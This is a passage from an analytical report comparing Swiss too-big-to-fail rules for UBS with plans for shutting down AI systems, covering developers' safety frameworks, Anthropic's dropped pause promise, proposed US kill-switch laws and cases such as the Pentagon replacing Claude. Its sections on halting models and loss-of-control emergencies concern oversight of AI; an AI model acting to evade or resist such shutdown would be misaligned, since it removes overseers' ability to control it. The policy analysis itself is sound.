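UBS is right that Switzerland would be stricter than other countries on this point, but the objection is weakened because few other countries have a bank so large compared with their economy. UBS would bear a real cost, but the government's figure of 15.5 percent suggests that the group as a whole would not end up with an unusual amount of capital.

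At the end of August, the economic committee of the Council of States, the smaller chamber of parliament, proposed a compromise. Foreign subsidiaries would still need full backing, but half of it could be AT1 bonds, according to economiesuisse (2026), the main Swiss business federation. The finance minister, Karin Keller-Sutter, called the compromise a fire accelerant, according to Kleinschmidt (2026) in *«Brandbeschleuniger»*.

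The compromise would work only if the authorities could use AT1 bonds early, while the bank could still recover. Tarullo had considered this the hardest part of any recovery strategy. If the authorities wait until the case for conversion is overwhelming, it is probably too late to save the bank, but if they act earlier, they impose losses on investors when the bank might still have raised money in other ways.

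On 23 September the full Council of States voted for 90 percent in common equity (Siegert, 2026, *What the too-big-to-fail Swiss parliament vote means for UBS*). The equivalent committee of the National Council, the larger chamber, voted the same way on 24 November (*Lex UBS*, news report, 2026). The committee vote was 13 to 12, and UBS put the cost at about USD 16 billion (Colliander, 2026, *Bakslag för UBS*). The full National Council still had to vote. UBS was by then preparing to lose the dispute, according to a press report cited by Pejakovic (2026, *UBS stellt sich laut Bericht auf Niederlage im Kapitalstreit ein*).

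UBS's estimate is consistent with the government's. Moving from 45 to 100 percent requires about USD 20 billion in capital, so moving from 45 to 90 percent should require about USD 16.4 billion. The two sides disagree much less about the amount of capital than about whether it is worth its price.

In the example above, the 90 percent rule would reduce the requirement by 36 after a loss of 40, leaving a shortfall of 4 instead of 22. In April the Federal Council had dismissed partial backing as ineffective. That judgment seems too harsh for 90 percent backing, which would close about four fifths of the shortfall.

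In *‘Switzerland has spoken’. Will UBS leave?*, Foy (2026) described UBS's options as ranging from retaining billions in extra capital to shrinking its international business. A smaller foreign business would make UBS easier to resolve, although shareholders would not welcome it. The government had rejected a more direct way to achieve this, making UBS separate its American business. It considered both that requirement and a general leverage ratio of 15 percent disproportionate.

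### The backstop, still not law

The Federal Council sent parliament a bill for a permanent public liquidity backstop in September 2023. Two months later the economic committee of the Council of States suspended work on the bill to wait for the government's wider analysis, according to The Swiss Times' *Commission for state liquidity protection of large banks* (2023). The committee returned to the bill only in 2026 and clearly supported the backstop on 13 October, according to La Télé's *Backstop de liquidité public soutenu en commission, UBS traitée à part* (2026).

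The bill would provide a basis in ordinary law for guaranteed loans like those of March 2023. Ministers would no longer have to write that legal basis during a run, and FINMA could tell foreign authorities in advance where the money for a resolution might come from.

Banks would have no right to a loan, however, as Raiffeisen (2026), a Swiss cooperative bank that would also be covered, stressed in a position paper. The authorities would have discretion over whether to lend once a restructuring had begun or was imminent and the financial system and the economy faced serious damage. The SNB would therefore keep its de facto veto over a resolution.

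The same condition weakens the parliamentary committee's view that a backstop could have restored confidence in the autumn of 2022. Under this bill, the authorities would first have had to treat a restructuring as imminent, which would also have frightened customers.

Most of the argument in parliament has been about who should pay. The government wants systemically important banks to pay an annual fee, even if they never borrow. Raiffeisen replied that the government had itself argued in 2023 against charging such a premium for a loan that no bank is entitled to, and had added the fee only after the consultation. Raiffeisen proposed instead that a bank pay for ten years after using the backstop. The committee voted 7 to 5 to propose charging the advance fee only to UBS, because it considers foreign business much riskier.

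Raiffeisen has an interest in not paying, but its point about the missing entitlement is fair. However, a bank that pays only after a rescue may be too weak to pay much. The fee could also encourage banks to prepare more collateral for SNB loans. In the text that Raiffeisen reproduces, the fee depends on a bank's total exposure minus its capital, its liquid assets and the collateral it has prepared for those loans.

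### More powers for FINMA and more collateral for the SNB

The rest of the package is at an earlier stage. On 12 August 2026 the government opened a consultation, which ran until 19 November, on further changes to the Banking Act and the Liquidity Ordinance. The Federal Council's August announcement, *Too-big-to-fail regulations* (2026), explains that FINMA could impose measures earlier when it sees risks at a bank and would normally have to publish the outcome of completed proceedings. FINMA could also fine banks up to 10 percent of their annual operating income, according to the Federal Department of Finance.

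Banks with 250 or more employees would have to record which senior manager is responsible for which decisions. Systemically important banks would have to hold back part of their top managers' variable pay and be able to reclaim it.

These powers address FINMA's complaint that it could not make Credit Suisse obey. They could have mattered most before 2022, when the regulatory filter kept the parent bank formally within the rules. Tarullo noted that the International Monetary Fund had already found in 2019 that FINMA's authority to make banks correct such qualitative problems was unclear.

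But FINMA seldom issued formal rulings under the powers it had. A new law can remove its doubts about whether it may act, but it may still hesitate because acting could alarm customers. The Swiss Bankers Association's *The SBA supports targeted reforms but firmly rejects FINMA as a ‘super-authority’* (2026) warns, by contrast, that FINMA would become too powerful. The association also argued that a crisis at one bank does not justify stricter rules for all the others. FINMA (2026) wants parliament to adopt the whole package of measures, especially the preventive ones.

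The bankers do support the changes to liquidity. Systemically important banks would have to prepare a minimum amount of collateral for loans from the SNB or foreign central banks, and the law would make that collateral easier to transfer. The Swiss National Bank (2026) said that it can lend when needed only if banks can transfer their assets to it. These changes are probably among the most useful parts of the reform, since Credit Suisse lacked such collateral in 2022. Banks may still fear that customers would react badly to a loan.

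### Resolution tools and AT1 bonds

The August proposals would also tighten the requirements for recovery and resolution plans and make several resolution strategies more feasible. FINMA had a single strategy in 2023. With several, it could in principle keep parts of UBS open, sell others and wind down the rest, depending on what had gone wrong.

Each additional strategy is usable only if it has its own valuation, legal documents and agreements with foreign authorities. Selling UBS in parts also requires buyers at a time when other banks may be under pressure too. Still, finding several banks to buy parts of UBS seems more likely than finding one that could take over all of it.

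The government has made the least progress on AT1 bonds. In April it postponed its planned changes to wait for international developments, and its August announcement did not mention a new statutory power to write the bonds down. Some members of parliament considered such a power, and the finance department's overview includes two expert assessments of a proposal to the Council of States committee that would have strengthened the role of AT1 bonds at a bank that is still operating.

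Waiting is risky while the appeal over the 2023 write-down is pending. If the authorities again preferred a rescue outside resolution, they would have to rely on the bonds' contracts or issue another emergency decree.

### Would the state nationalise UBS?

The sale of Credit Suisse has arguably made a future resolution more credible. The authorities no longer have a domestic buyer to turn to, so they would have to use the plan. Investors in UBS should know this and watch the bank more closely.

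This is unconvincing because ordinary bankruptcy is not the only alternative. The government prepared temporary public ownership of Credit Suisse in a few days, and it could do the same for UBS. Some politicians want to make that easier. The Swiss Parliament's (2025) agenda for December 2025 includes a request by Beat Rieder, a member of the Council of States, about introducing temporary nationalisation into Swiss banking law.

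The invented minister who gives later costs a weight of 0.2 shows how the two arguments interact. Resolution again has a 10 percent chance of causing a crisis that costs 500, so its expected cost is 50. This time there is no buyer, and public ownership costs 40 now and 150 later, which the minister counts as 70 (40 plus 0.2 × 150). The minister chooses resolution, so losing the buyer has led to the plan being used.

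Now suppose that a failed resolution of a bank as large as UBS would cost 1,000. Resolution would then have an expected cost of 100, but the minister counts the cost of nationalisation as only 70 and so nationalises the bank. At full weight, public ownership would cost 190, so resolution would still be better for society. The minister would choose it only if the chance of a crisis fell below 7 percent.

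The lack of a buyer and the bank's size therefore have opposite effects, and nobody has measured which is stronger. If UBS failed suddenly when investors were nervous, the state rescue that Tarullo forecasts seems more likely than not. His forecast is less convincing for a slow decline like Credit Suisse's, in which the authorities would have months to settle the loans and decide together whether they trust the plan. The state's capacity also matters, because investors would have to believe that the government could pay to rescue a bank larger than its economy.

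Parliament could make shareholders and bondholders bear the first losses by allowing public ownership of UBS only after FINMA has cancelled the bank's shares and converted its bonds. Congress similarly restricted the American exception to banks that the FDIC has already taken over. State ownership might then reassure customers, which nobody could do for a resolved Credit Suisse. The Federal Council could still override Parliament's restriction by emergency decree, as it overrode Swiss merger law in 2023.

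## Plans for shutting down AI systems, 2023 to 2026

If UBS fails, FINMA may order its resolution, whereas AI companies wrote most of the plans for stopping their own systems and usually decide whether to carry them out. The plans are most detailed for models still in development, which few outsiders depend on. They give much less guidance to a hospital or bank that already uses a model to run part of its business and needs to know what happens when the model stops.

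### What "shutdown" can mean

Developers create an AI model in a training run, in which thousands of chips spend weeks or months adjusting the model's internal numbers, called weights. A developer can halt the run and resume it later from a saved copy. The developer loses time and pays for idle chips, but customers can keep using existing models.

Once a model is on sale, the developer can withdraw it and leave older models available. Developers regularly withdraw models for commercial reasons. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, normally gives customers at least 60 days' notice so that they can test a replacement. In an emergency, customers might get no notice. A developer can withdraw only the copies it controls, so if it has published the weights, anyone who downloaded them can keep running the model.

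Switching off a whole service is more drastic than withdrawing one model, because customers have no older model to switch to and every product built on the service stops working. A company can also run out of money even if its models are safe. Someone then has to decide who gets the weights and who pays for the chips that customers are still using.

| Action | Who feels it first | Written plan |
|---|---|---|
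| Halting a training run | The developer | Yes, in developers' safety frameworks |
| Withdrawing a released model | Customers using that model | In part: rules for the decision, and notice periods for routine retirements |
| Switching off a service | Everyone whose products run on it | Mainly the customers' own contingency plans |
| Winding up the company | Customers, creditors and staff | Ordinary insolvency law; the safety frameworks deal with dangerous models |

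### The developers' own frameworks

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, consisted of if-then commitments (Anthropic, 2026). If a model gained a certain dangerous ability, such as helping someone produce biological weapons, the company would need stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. If Anthropic couldn't provide them in time, it would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", according to the original wording quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

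OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, adopted a similar framework later in 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, compares the policies of twelve developers.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability thresholds. A model with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI may not release it without sufficient safeguards. A model with "Critical" capability could open up new routes to severe harm, and the framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize the associated risks during development, irrespective of deployment plans". The April 2025 version required OpenAI to halt development of such a model until it had worked out what those safeguards should be. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of senior staff, recommends what to do, and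 the company's leadership decides.

An escape clause in the same version let OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without similar protections (*OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements*, 2025). In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds, most of which dated from 2023 (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026).

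Google DeepMind's version of the trigger is the critical capability level, the point at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company adds protections. On its website, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* promises "proactive mitigation plans to ensure severe risks are mitigated" when a model reaches such a level. The framework's first version, from 2024, was more specific about late protections. Google would put deployment or development on hold, or use additional protocols. The option of using additional protocols left the company a good deal of freedom. Version 3.1, of April 2026, added a section on governance, but a review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, described that section as thin and the company as still relying on its own judgment with little outside accountability.

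In banking terms, these are recovery plans, which a company writes and carries out itself. Credit Suisse's managers refused to take the larger measures in theirs, but FINMA at least had to approve the plan, and it had its own resolution plan in case the bank's plan failed.

The triggers also depend on judgment, as the point of non-viability does. Anthropic found its thresholds "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing doesn't prove that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

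### What governments added

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework, to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below those thresholds. This is the clearest promise to stop in any of the international texts, but it is voluntary, and each company sets its own thresholds.

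California's legislature went further that summer with SB 1047, a bill covering models that cost more than USD 100 million to train and needed a very large amount of computing. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to be able to shut it down completely, including every copy it controlled, and to state in writing when it would do so. Operators of large computing centres would have needed a similar ability to shut down their customers' models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it singled out models by size and cost, whether or not they were used in risky settings.

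The EU set out its requirements in a code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025. Companies can follow the code to show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main AI law. A company that signs has to decide whether a model's systemic risks, meaning risks large enough to affect society as a whole, are acceptable. If they aren't, it has to take further measures before going ahead, which can include withholding, restricting or recalling the model. Under the Act itself, the European Commission can ask a company to withdraw a model from the EU market and fine it if it refuses. This power is the closest to FINMA's power over a bank in any of the texts that took effect, but it covers only the EU market, so the model could keep running elsewhere.

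California tried again with SB 53, which dropped the shutdown requirement. Newsom signed it in September 2025. It requires developers of the most powerful models, if their annual revenue is above USD 500 million, to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with later laws in New York and Illinois, which also focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

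| Text | Trigger for stopping | Who decides | What must be ready | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' frameworks, from 2023 | A dangerous ability without sufficient safeguards | The developer | Tests and safeguards | None of their own |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | A risk above the developer's threshold | The developer | A published framework | None |
| SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | Conditions the developer writes down in advance | The developer | A working shutdown switch | Up to 10 percent of the cost of the training compute, 30 percent for repeat violations |
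| EU code and AI Act, 2025 | Unacceptable systemic risk | The developer, then the European Commission | Risk assessment and safety framework | Up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher |
| SB 53, in force since 2026 | Whatever the developer's framework contains | The developer | Published framework, incident reporting | Up to USD 1 million per violation |

SB 53 makes a voluntary promise enforceable in court, because a company that breaks its own published framework can be fined up to USD 1 million. But that is at most 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for any company the law covers. A company may also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

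Companies can also keep their compliance documents separate from their more ambitious safety policies. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework for the Californian and European rules, and its Preparedness Framework also covers practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework. California therefore does not necessarily enforce a promise to pause that appears in a company's best-known safety policy.

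### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its policy with a version that no longer committed it to pause unilaterally. The new text separates the safeguards Anthropic will adopt regardless of what its competitors do from those it recommends to the whole industry. It also requires the company to publish nonbinding safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks of its models. Outside experts must review the reports in some circumstances.

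Anthropic gave three reasons. First, the ambiguous thresholds made it hard to convince others that a danger had arrived. Second, governments had moved slowly, and American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Third, no company could meet some of the stricter requirements alone. For example, the research institute RAND described the hardest level of protection against theft by the most capable states as "currently not possible", and reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies.

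Anthropic also argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). The company cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider, reported by Firstpost.

Many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had simply broken its word, according to Zvi's commentary on the change, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Some concluded that no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything, and asked why anyone else would make a promise that Anthropic could not keep.

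Anthropic had always said the policy would change, and to its credit it wrote openly that it was restructuring the policy before its models reached the higher levels. But that timing meant the promise to pause was never tested. The parts it did have to carry out worked reasonably well. In May 2025 Anthropic activated its third level of safeguards, which included automatic filters against help with chemical and biological weapons, at what it called a reasonable cost.

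Even then, Anthropic adjusted its rules as it went, and it keeps a public log of the changes. In 2024 it finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, then extended the interval to six months, explaining that rushing made the tests worse. In May 2025, the same month it activated the third level, it amended a footnote so that the security standard no longer had to cover sophisticated insiders. Each change was small and had an explanation, but an AI developer can rewrite its own plan when a deadline becomes awkward, which Credit Suisse could not have done with FINMA's resolution plan.

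Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member who defended the new policy as an alternative to "tying [ourselves] to the mast". The phrase refers to Odysseus, who knew he would want to steer towards the Sirens once he heard them, so he had his crew tie him to the mast to prevent it. Anthropic's original promise could not bind the company in this way, because the company could release itself from it.

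Anthropic's decision to revise the promise looks partly like a case of time inconsistency. Anthropic had hoped that the policy would push its own staff to build safeguards and encourage competitors to adopt similar frameworks. By 2026 the policy had done much of both, and most of the burden of keeping the promise still lay ahead. But Anthropic had also expected governments to help by the time the hardest safeguards were needed, and they hadn't. A company as committed as before might have revised the promise on that evidence. Like the sale of Credit Suisse, the decision is consistent with both time inconsistency and a response to new information.

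Anthropic's strongest argument is that a pause by one company might achieve little. That is a good reason to want a rule that binds everyone, but a weaker one for dropping the promise before such a rule exists, because a costly pause by a leading developer might have been one of the few things that could move a government to act. The decision is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, in which Anthropic promised not to develop a model whose risks it could not keep tolerable, with no exception for what competitors were doing.

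In April 2026, after questions from readers, Anthropic added that it would "remain free to take measures such as pausing the development" of its systems whenever it saw fit. Any company has that freedom, but the earlier promise had set a condition in advance under which Anthropic would no longer have a choice.

### Who could order a halt under the American proposals

By late 2026 several members of Congress wanted to give that decision to the government. In July, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill that would require a "kill switch" for the most powerful models. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down or limit a model in certain emergencies, including a loss of control. A company without a working switch would face a fine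 of up to USD 2 million a day, and one that ignored an order up to USD 20 million a day.

The penalties in both bills are large. If the computing for a model cost USD 1 billion, the maximum penalty for a first violation under SB 1047 would have been USD 100 million. A company that defied a shutdown order under the Lieu and Moran bill could owe the same amount after five days.

Three broader proposals followed. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared them on 4 December. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

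- **FRONTIER Act** (Representative Lori Trahan). The government could block a model, but the bill sets no binding federal safety standards for it to apply.
- **MONITOR Act** (Senator Adam Schiff). A developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model, so the government could stop a release simply by withholding it.
- **SAFE AI Act** (Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy). The Commerce Secretary could block a release and issue emergency orders to halt a model. The department's AI testing centre could also limit how fast a company's models gain new abilities, or how much computing and other resources go into them.

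Most of these powers apply before release, when few people outside the company depend on the model. The exception is the SAFE AI Act's emergency orders, which its sponsors intend for "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). That phrase leaves a lot to the Secretary's judgment.

The SAFE AI Act's emergency power would take effect almost immediately, but most of its other provisions would take 18 months. Until then, the Secretary could probably order a halt without most of the inspectors and standards that would help in deciding when one was necessary. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the bill's biggest problem. If Congress also passed the Lieu and Moran bill, two departments could order a shutdown, and someone would have to decide in advance which acts first.

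Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, supports giving the government some of this power. In November, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a law that would let the government block risky training runs and would set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. Amodei still considers a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He believes that companies can build AI safely and adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop", but this promise has no trigger except the company's own belief.

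Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported that the proposals were received coldly outside Anthropic. Some of the distrust probably goes back to October, when Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the draft might even have made it legally harder to keep a dangerous model off the market.

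### Keeping vital services running

A bank resolution is supposed to stop the failing part of a bank while customers can still make payments. AI shutdown plans do badly by this standard because they describe in detail when a model is too dangerous to train or sell, but include very little about the people who would lose access to it.

SB 1047 was a partial exception because it would have required developers to take into account, "as appropriate", the risk that shutting down a model would disrupt critical infrastructure such as power or water. It would not have required them to prepare a replacement for the model.

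Financial regulators have made more progress in preparing customers to lose a supplier. Since January 2025 an EU law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act, has required banks and insurers to have exit strategies for technology suppliers that support their critical functions. These include AI suppliers if a critical function depends on them. European supervisors also oversee the most important suppliers directly, and their first list, in November 2025, included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. In Britain, suppliers that the Treasury designates as critical to the financial system must prepare for the end of their services. A hospital or a water company may have no comparable duty to plan for losing a supplier.

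A customer's exit plan that works when one customer leaves may fail if thousands leave on the same afternoon. Suppose three AI providers each have enough chips for 100 units of work and are running 85. If one stops, its customers need to move 85 units, but the other two providers have room for only 30. The remaining 55 units, more than a fifth of the work the three were doing, would have no provider.

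Suppose that only 20 of the 85 units are vital, such as hospital work or payments, and the rest can wait a week. The spare chips are then enough, provided that the remaining providers have a list of which customers to take first and those customers have already tested the other models. In this invented example, the list is missing. Swiss banking law handles the same problem by identifying in advance which of a bank's services the country cannot do without.

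A full equivalent of a bank's resolution plan would need more than the list. The developer would have to keep an older or simpler model ready for vital customers and rehearse the switch with them. Some authority would need the power to give those customers priority at competing providers. None of this requires unusual technology, but someone would have to pay for it, and keeping spare chips idle would be expensive when demand for them is high.

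Shutting down an AI model poses a problem with no good parallel in banking, because a hospital and an attacker may be using the same weights. Credit Suisse's losses could have fallen on its holding company while its subsidiary banks stayed open. An AI developer can try to keep the model available to vetted customers and cut off everyone else, but this works only if it has vetted them beforehand. When the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from two new Anthropic models in June 2026, the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time and suspended access for everyone.

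If the danger is the model's own behaviour, separating users doesn't help, and the only safe replacement is a different model. A model trained by the same company with similar methods might share the fault, so a competitor's model is a better backup, but it is harder for customers to switch to at short notice.

When a whole AI company fails, its models may be sound even though its money has run out. American bankruptcy law allows a company to keep operating while it reorganises its debts. But an AI developer would still have to pay for chips and electricity every day, and converting its debts into shares, as in a bail-in, would bring in no cash. Lenders might provide some if the business looked worth saving. Otherwise the service could stop within days, and the court's main task would be to get a good price for the assets. The most valuable of these might be the model weights, including those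 of models the company had judged too dangerous to release.

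## Whether AI shutdown plans would be used under pressure

Several writers have compared AI companies with large banks, mostly to ask whether governments would have to rescue them. Jeff Schmid, the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, has asked whether AI is becoming another sector too big to fail, according to The Next Web's *A Fed official is asking whether AI is becoming ‘too big’*. The Fulcrum, an American news site, wants lawmakers to learn from the faults of the Dodd-Frank Act, the banking reform of 2010, before an AI lab gets into financial trouble. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) suggests obligations that grow with an AI company's systemic importance, as they do for global banks. Leicht's *How To Grow Too Big To Fail* compares OpenAI with the British East India Company, which Britain rescued in the 1770s because the company was too important to lose.

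Zhang argues in the newsletter *Are AI Companies Too Big to Fail?* that the comparison with banks is premature, because the economy would stop without banks but not yet without AI. Most companies' AI trials never get past testing. This argument is weaker for the American armed forces, which relied on a single AI model during a war in 2026.

Jeffery Zhang's *Too Scared to Use* (2026), a law article on American banks, raises the question of whether officials would use a prepared plan. The comparison below between AI shutdown plans and Credit Suisse is an inference from the Swiss record, not a finding of any author cited here.

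### Four attempts to stop something, 2023 to 2025

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. A nonprofit controlled the company, so the directors did not need the investors' consent. But Microsoft, which had invested about USD 13 billion, offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Many of them stood to gain from a planned share sale that valued OpenAI at about USD 86 billion. Four days later the board agreed to take Altman back, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him gave up their seats.

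ChatGPT kept running, so this was not a failed shutdown. An outside law firm later found that the directors had acted because they no longer trusted Altman, not because they were worried about the safety of OpenAI's products. But the directors had full legal authority and lost it within five days because they could not run the company without its staff. FINMA similarly had the power to resolve Credit Suisse but no money to lend.

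Italy's data protection authority had more success at the end of March 2023, when it ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, mainly because it saw no legal basis for collecting so much personal data and because OpenAI didn't check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and reopened it four weeks later with better privacy information, an age check and a form for objecting to the use of personal data. ChatGPT was only four months old, so few organisations depended on it. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that the output of Italian software developers fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while more people in Italy used tools to get around internet blocks.

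California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the driverless cars of Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, on 24 October 2023. Three weeks earlier, a human driver in San Francisco had hit a pedestrian and thrown her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her and dragged her about six metres as it pulled over. The department called the cars unsafe and said Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Passengers could take a taxi or a car from Waymo, a competitor. Two days after the suspension, Cruise stopped its driverless cars across the country, and it never reopened the service to the public. General Motors stopped funding the service in December 2024.

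OpenAI made the fourth decision itself, for commercial reasons. When it introduced GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT without notice. Business customers who used GPT-4o through their own software kept it. Many ordinary users had grown attached to its manner and protested, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good in February 2026, with about two weeks' notice, and said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day.

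### How the Pentagon gave up Claude

The fifth episode is the most useful because people were doing vital work with the system. Claude was the first AI model approved for the American military's classified networks. It was also part of Maven, a Palantir system that the military uses for intelligence analysis and targeting. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reports that an official said in mid-February 2026 that there would have to be "an orderly replacement" if the two sides parted.

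On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology, according to Nextgov's *Trump directs government to ‘immediately cease’ using Anthropic technology* (2026). PBS reported that the Pentagon got six months to stop using it, because it was already embedded in military platforms. The agency that relied most on Claude was therefore allowed to keep it longest. That was sensible in a contract dispute, but if Claude had been dangerous, the extra time would have left it running where a failure could do the most harm.

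On 3 March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The United States was then at war with Iran, and the Pentagon's chief AI officer said the department would need more than a month just to start moving away from its Anthropic products (Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026).

Users resisted the change, and Air Force Times (2026) described staff "slow-rolling" it because they were still building automated tasks with Claude. One federal agency's chief information officer planned to delay, hoping the two sides would settle before the deadline. Some staff went back to searching large datasets by hand in Excel. The head of one contractor estimated that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months. Scientific American explained that technicians had to remove each integration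 piece by piece, in an organisation where even installing Microsoft Office takes months.

The change went faster than that. On 10 September, shortly after the six months ran out, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other models and that Maven had moved months earlier (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He called it a mistake for the Pentagon to have been "solely reliant on one model". In October Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said that the military had replaced Claude with no operational impact. Stan (2026), in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*, listed models from xAI, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia among those now in use.

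Michael and Sankar both had reasons to make the change sound easy. Michael was defending a government decision, and Sankar sells the system that had to change. The contractors who warned of long delays had a reason to exaggerate, since they would have had to do the work. The dates are harder to dispute than these opinions. If most of the work moved within about six months, the change was slow for an emergency but much faster than forecast.

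| What someone tried to stop | Who decided | Who depended on it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's leadership of OpenAI, 2023 | OpenAI's board | Employees, Microsoft | Board gave in within five days |
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | Data protection authority | Consumers, some developers | Back after four weeks, with changes |
| Cruise's driverless cars, 2023 | California's Department of Motor Vehicles | Passengers | No public driverless service since |
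| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, 2025 | OpenAI | ChatGPT users | Back within days, withdrawn for good six months later |
| Claude in the US government, 2026 | President, Defense Secretary | Military units, contractors | Mostly replaced after about six months |

The two regulators got what they wanted immediately, but hardly anyone needed the services they stopped. None of the five decisions matched the case that the developers' safety frameworks describe, in which a company stops a valuable model because its own tests show it is too dangerous.

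### What a halt would cost Anthropic

A decision about whether to halt may be getting closer. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. It reports that many employees no longer believe their companies can safely release their most powerful internal models, and that some want to stop training new ones. Employees also fear that executives will choose profit over safety. Outsiders can't check these anonymous accounts, which describe what employees expect of executives and don't include a case where executives refused to halt. But the accounts show that the people who would have to carry out a halt are already discussing one.

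Anthropic's finances explain some of the fear. The company had revenue of USD 16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and commitments of USD 895.4 billion to buy and lease capacity (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue*, 2026). About USD 69.8 billion of the commitments is due in the 12 months after September 2026, and the last payments are due in 2045 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic’s $895 Billion in Infrastructure Commitments Run Through 2045*, 2026). Four quarters like the third would bring in USD 67.8 billion, slightly less than the payments due in those 12 months.

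If Anthropic had to stop selling all its models for three months, it would lose about USD 17 billion of revenue. Roughly the same amount would fall due in that time if the payments on its commitments are spread evenly. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) reports that USD 213.8 billion of the total depends on conditions or comes with termination rights, so Anthropic could get out of some contracts. It apparently cannot easily get out of the remaining three quarters or so.

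Withdrawing one model would cost much less, because many customers would switch to another Claude model. Halting a training run would not reduce revenue at first, and Anthropic could use some of the idle chips to serve existing customers. The cost would come later, when Anthropic had to meet its commitments without revenue from the model it had expected to sell. So Anthropic can afford to halt training for a few weeks, but an open-ended halt would require new funding or new terms for those commitments.

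### Six conditions, applied to AI

The obstacles to using the Credit Suisse plan, such as the presence of a buyer and the damage a failure would have done to Switzerland, suggest six conditions under which people are more likely to use a plan.

| Condition | Withdrawing a released model | Halting a training run |
|---|---|---|
| No tempting alternative | Poorly met | Very poorly met |
| One clear decider | Well met for a developer, poorly for a government | The same |
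| Continuity of service | Depends on the customer | Well met |
| Legal certainty | Fairly good for a developer, poor for a government | The same |
| Rehearsal | Technical steps only | Technical steps only |
| The decider does not bear the cost | Poorly met for a developer | Poorly met for a developer |

Credit Suisse had one realistic buyer, who might have refused. A developer with a dangerous model nearly always has a milder option than shutdown that needs nobody's consent. It can add a filter, block some users or watch the model more closely, and any of these may be enough. The temptation to avoid a shutdown is even stronger during training, because the developer can finish the run and promise not to release the result. Mills reports that staff at both companies are debating whether to reserve future models for internal use but, as Anthropic's own spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal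 doesn't make it safe."

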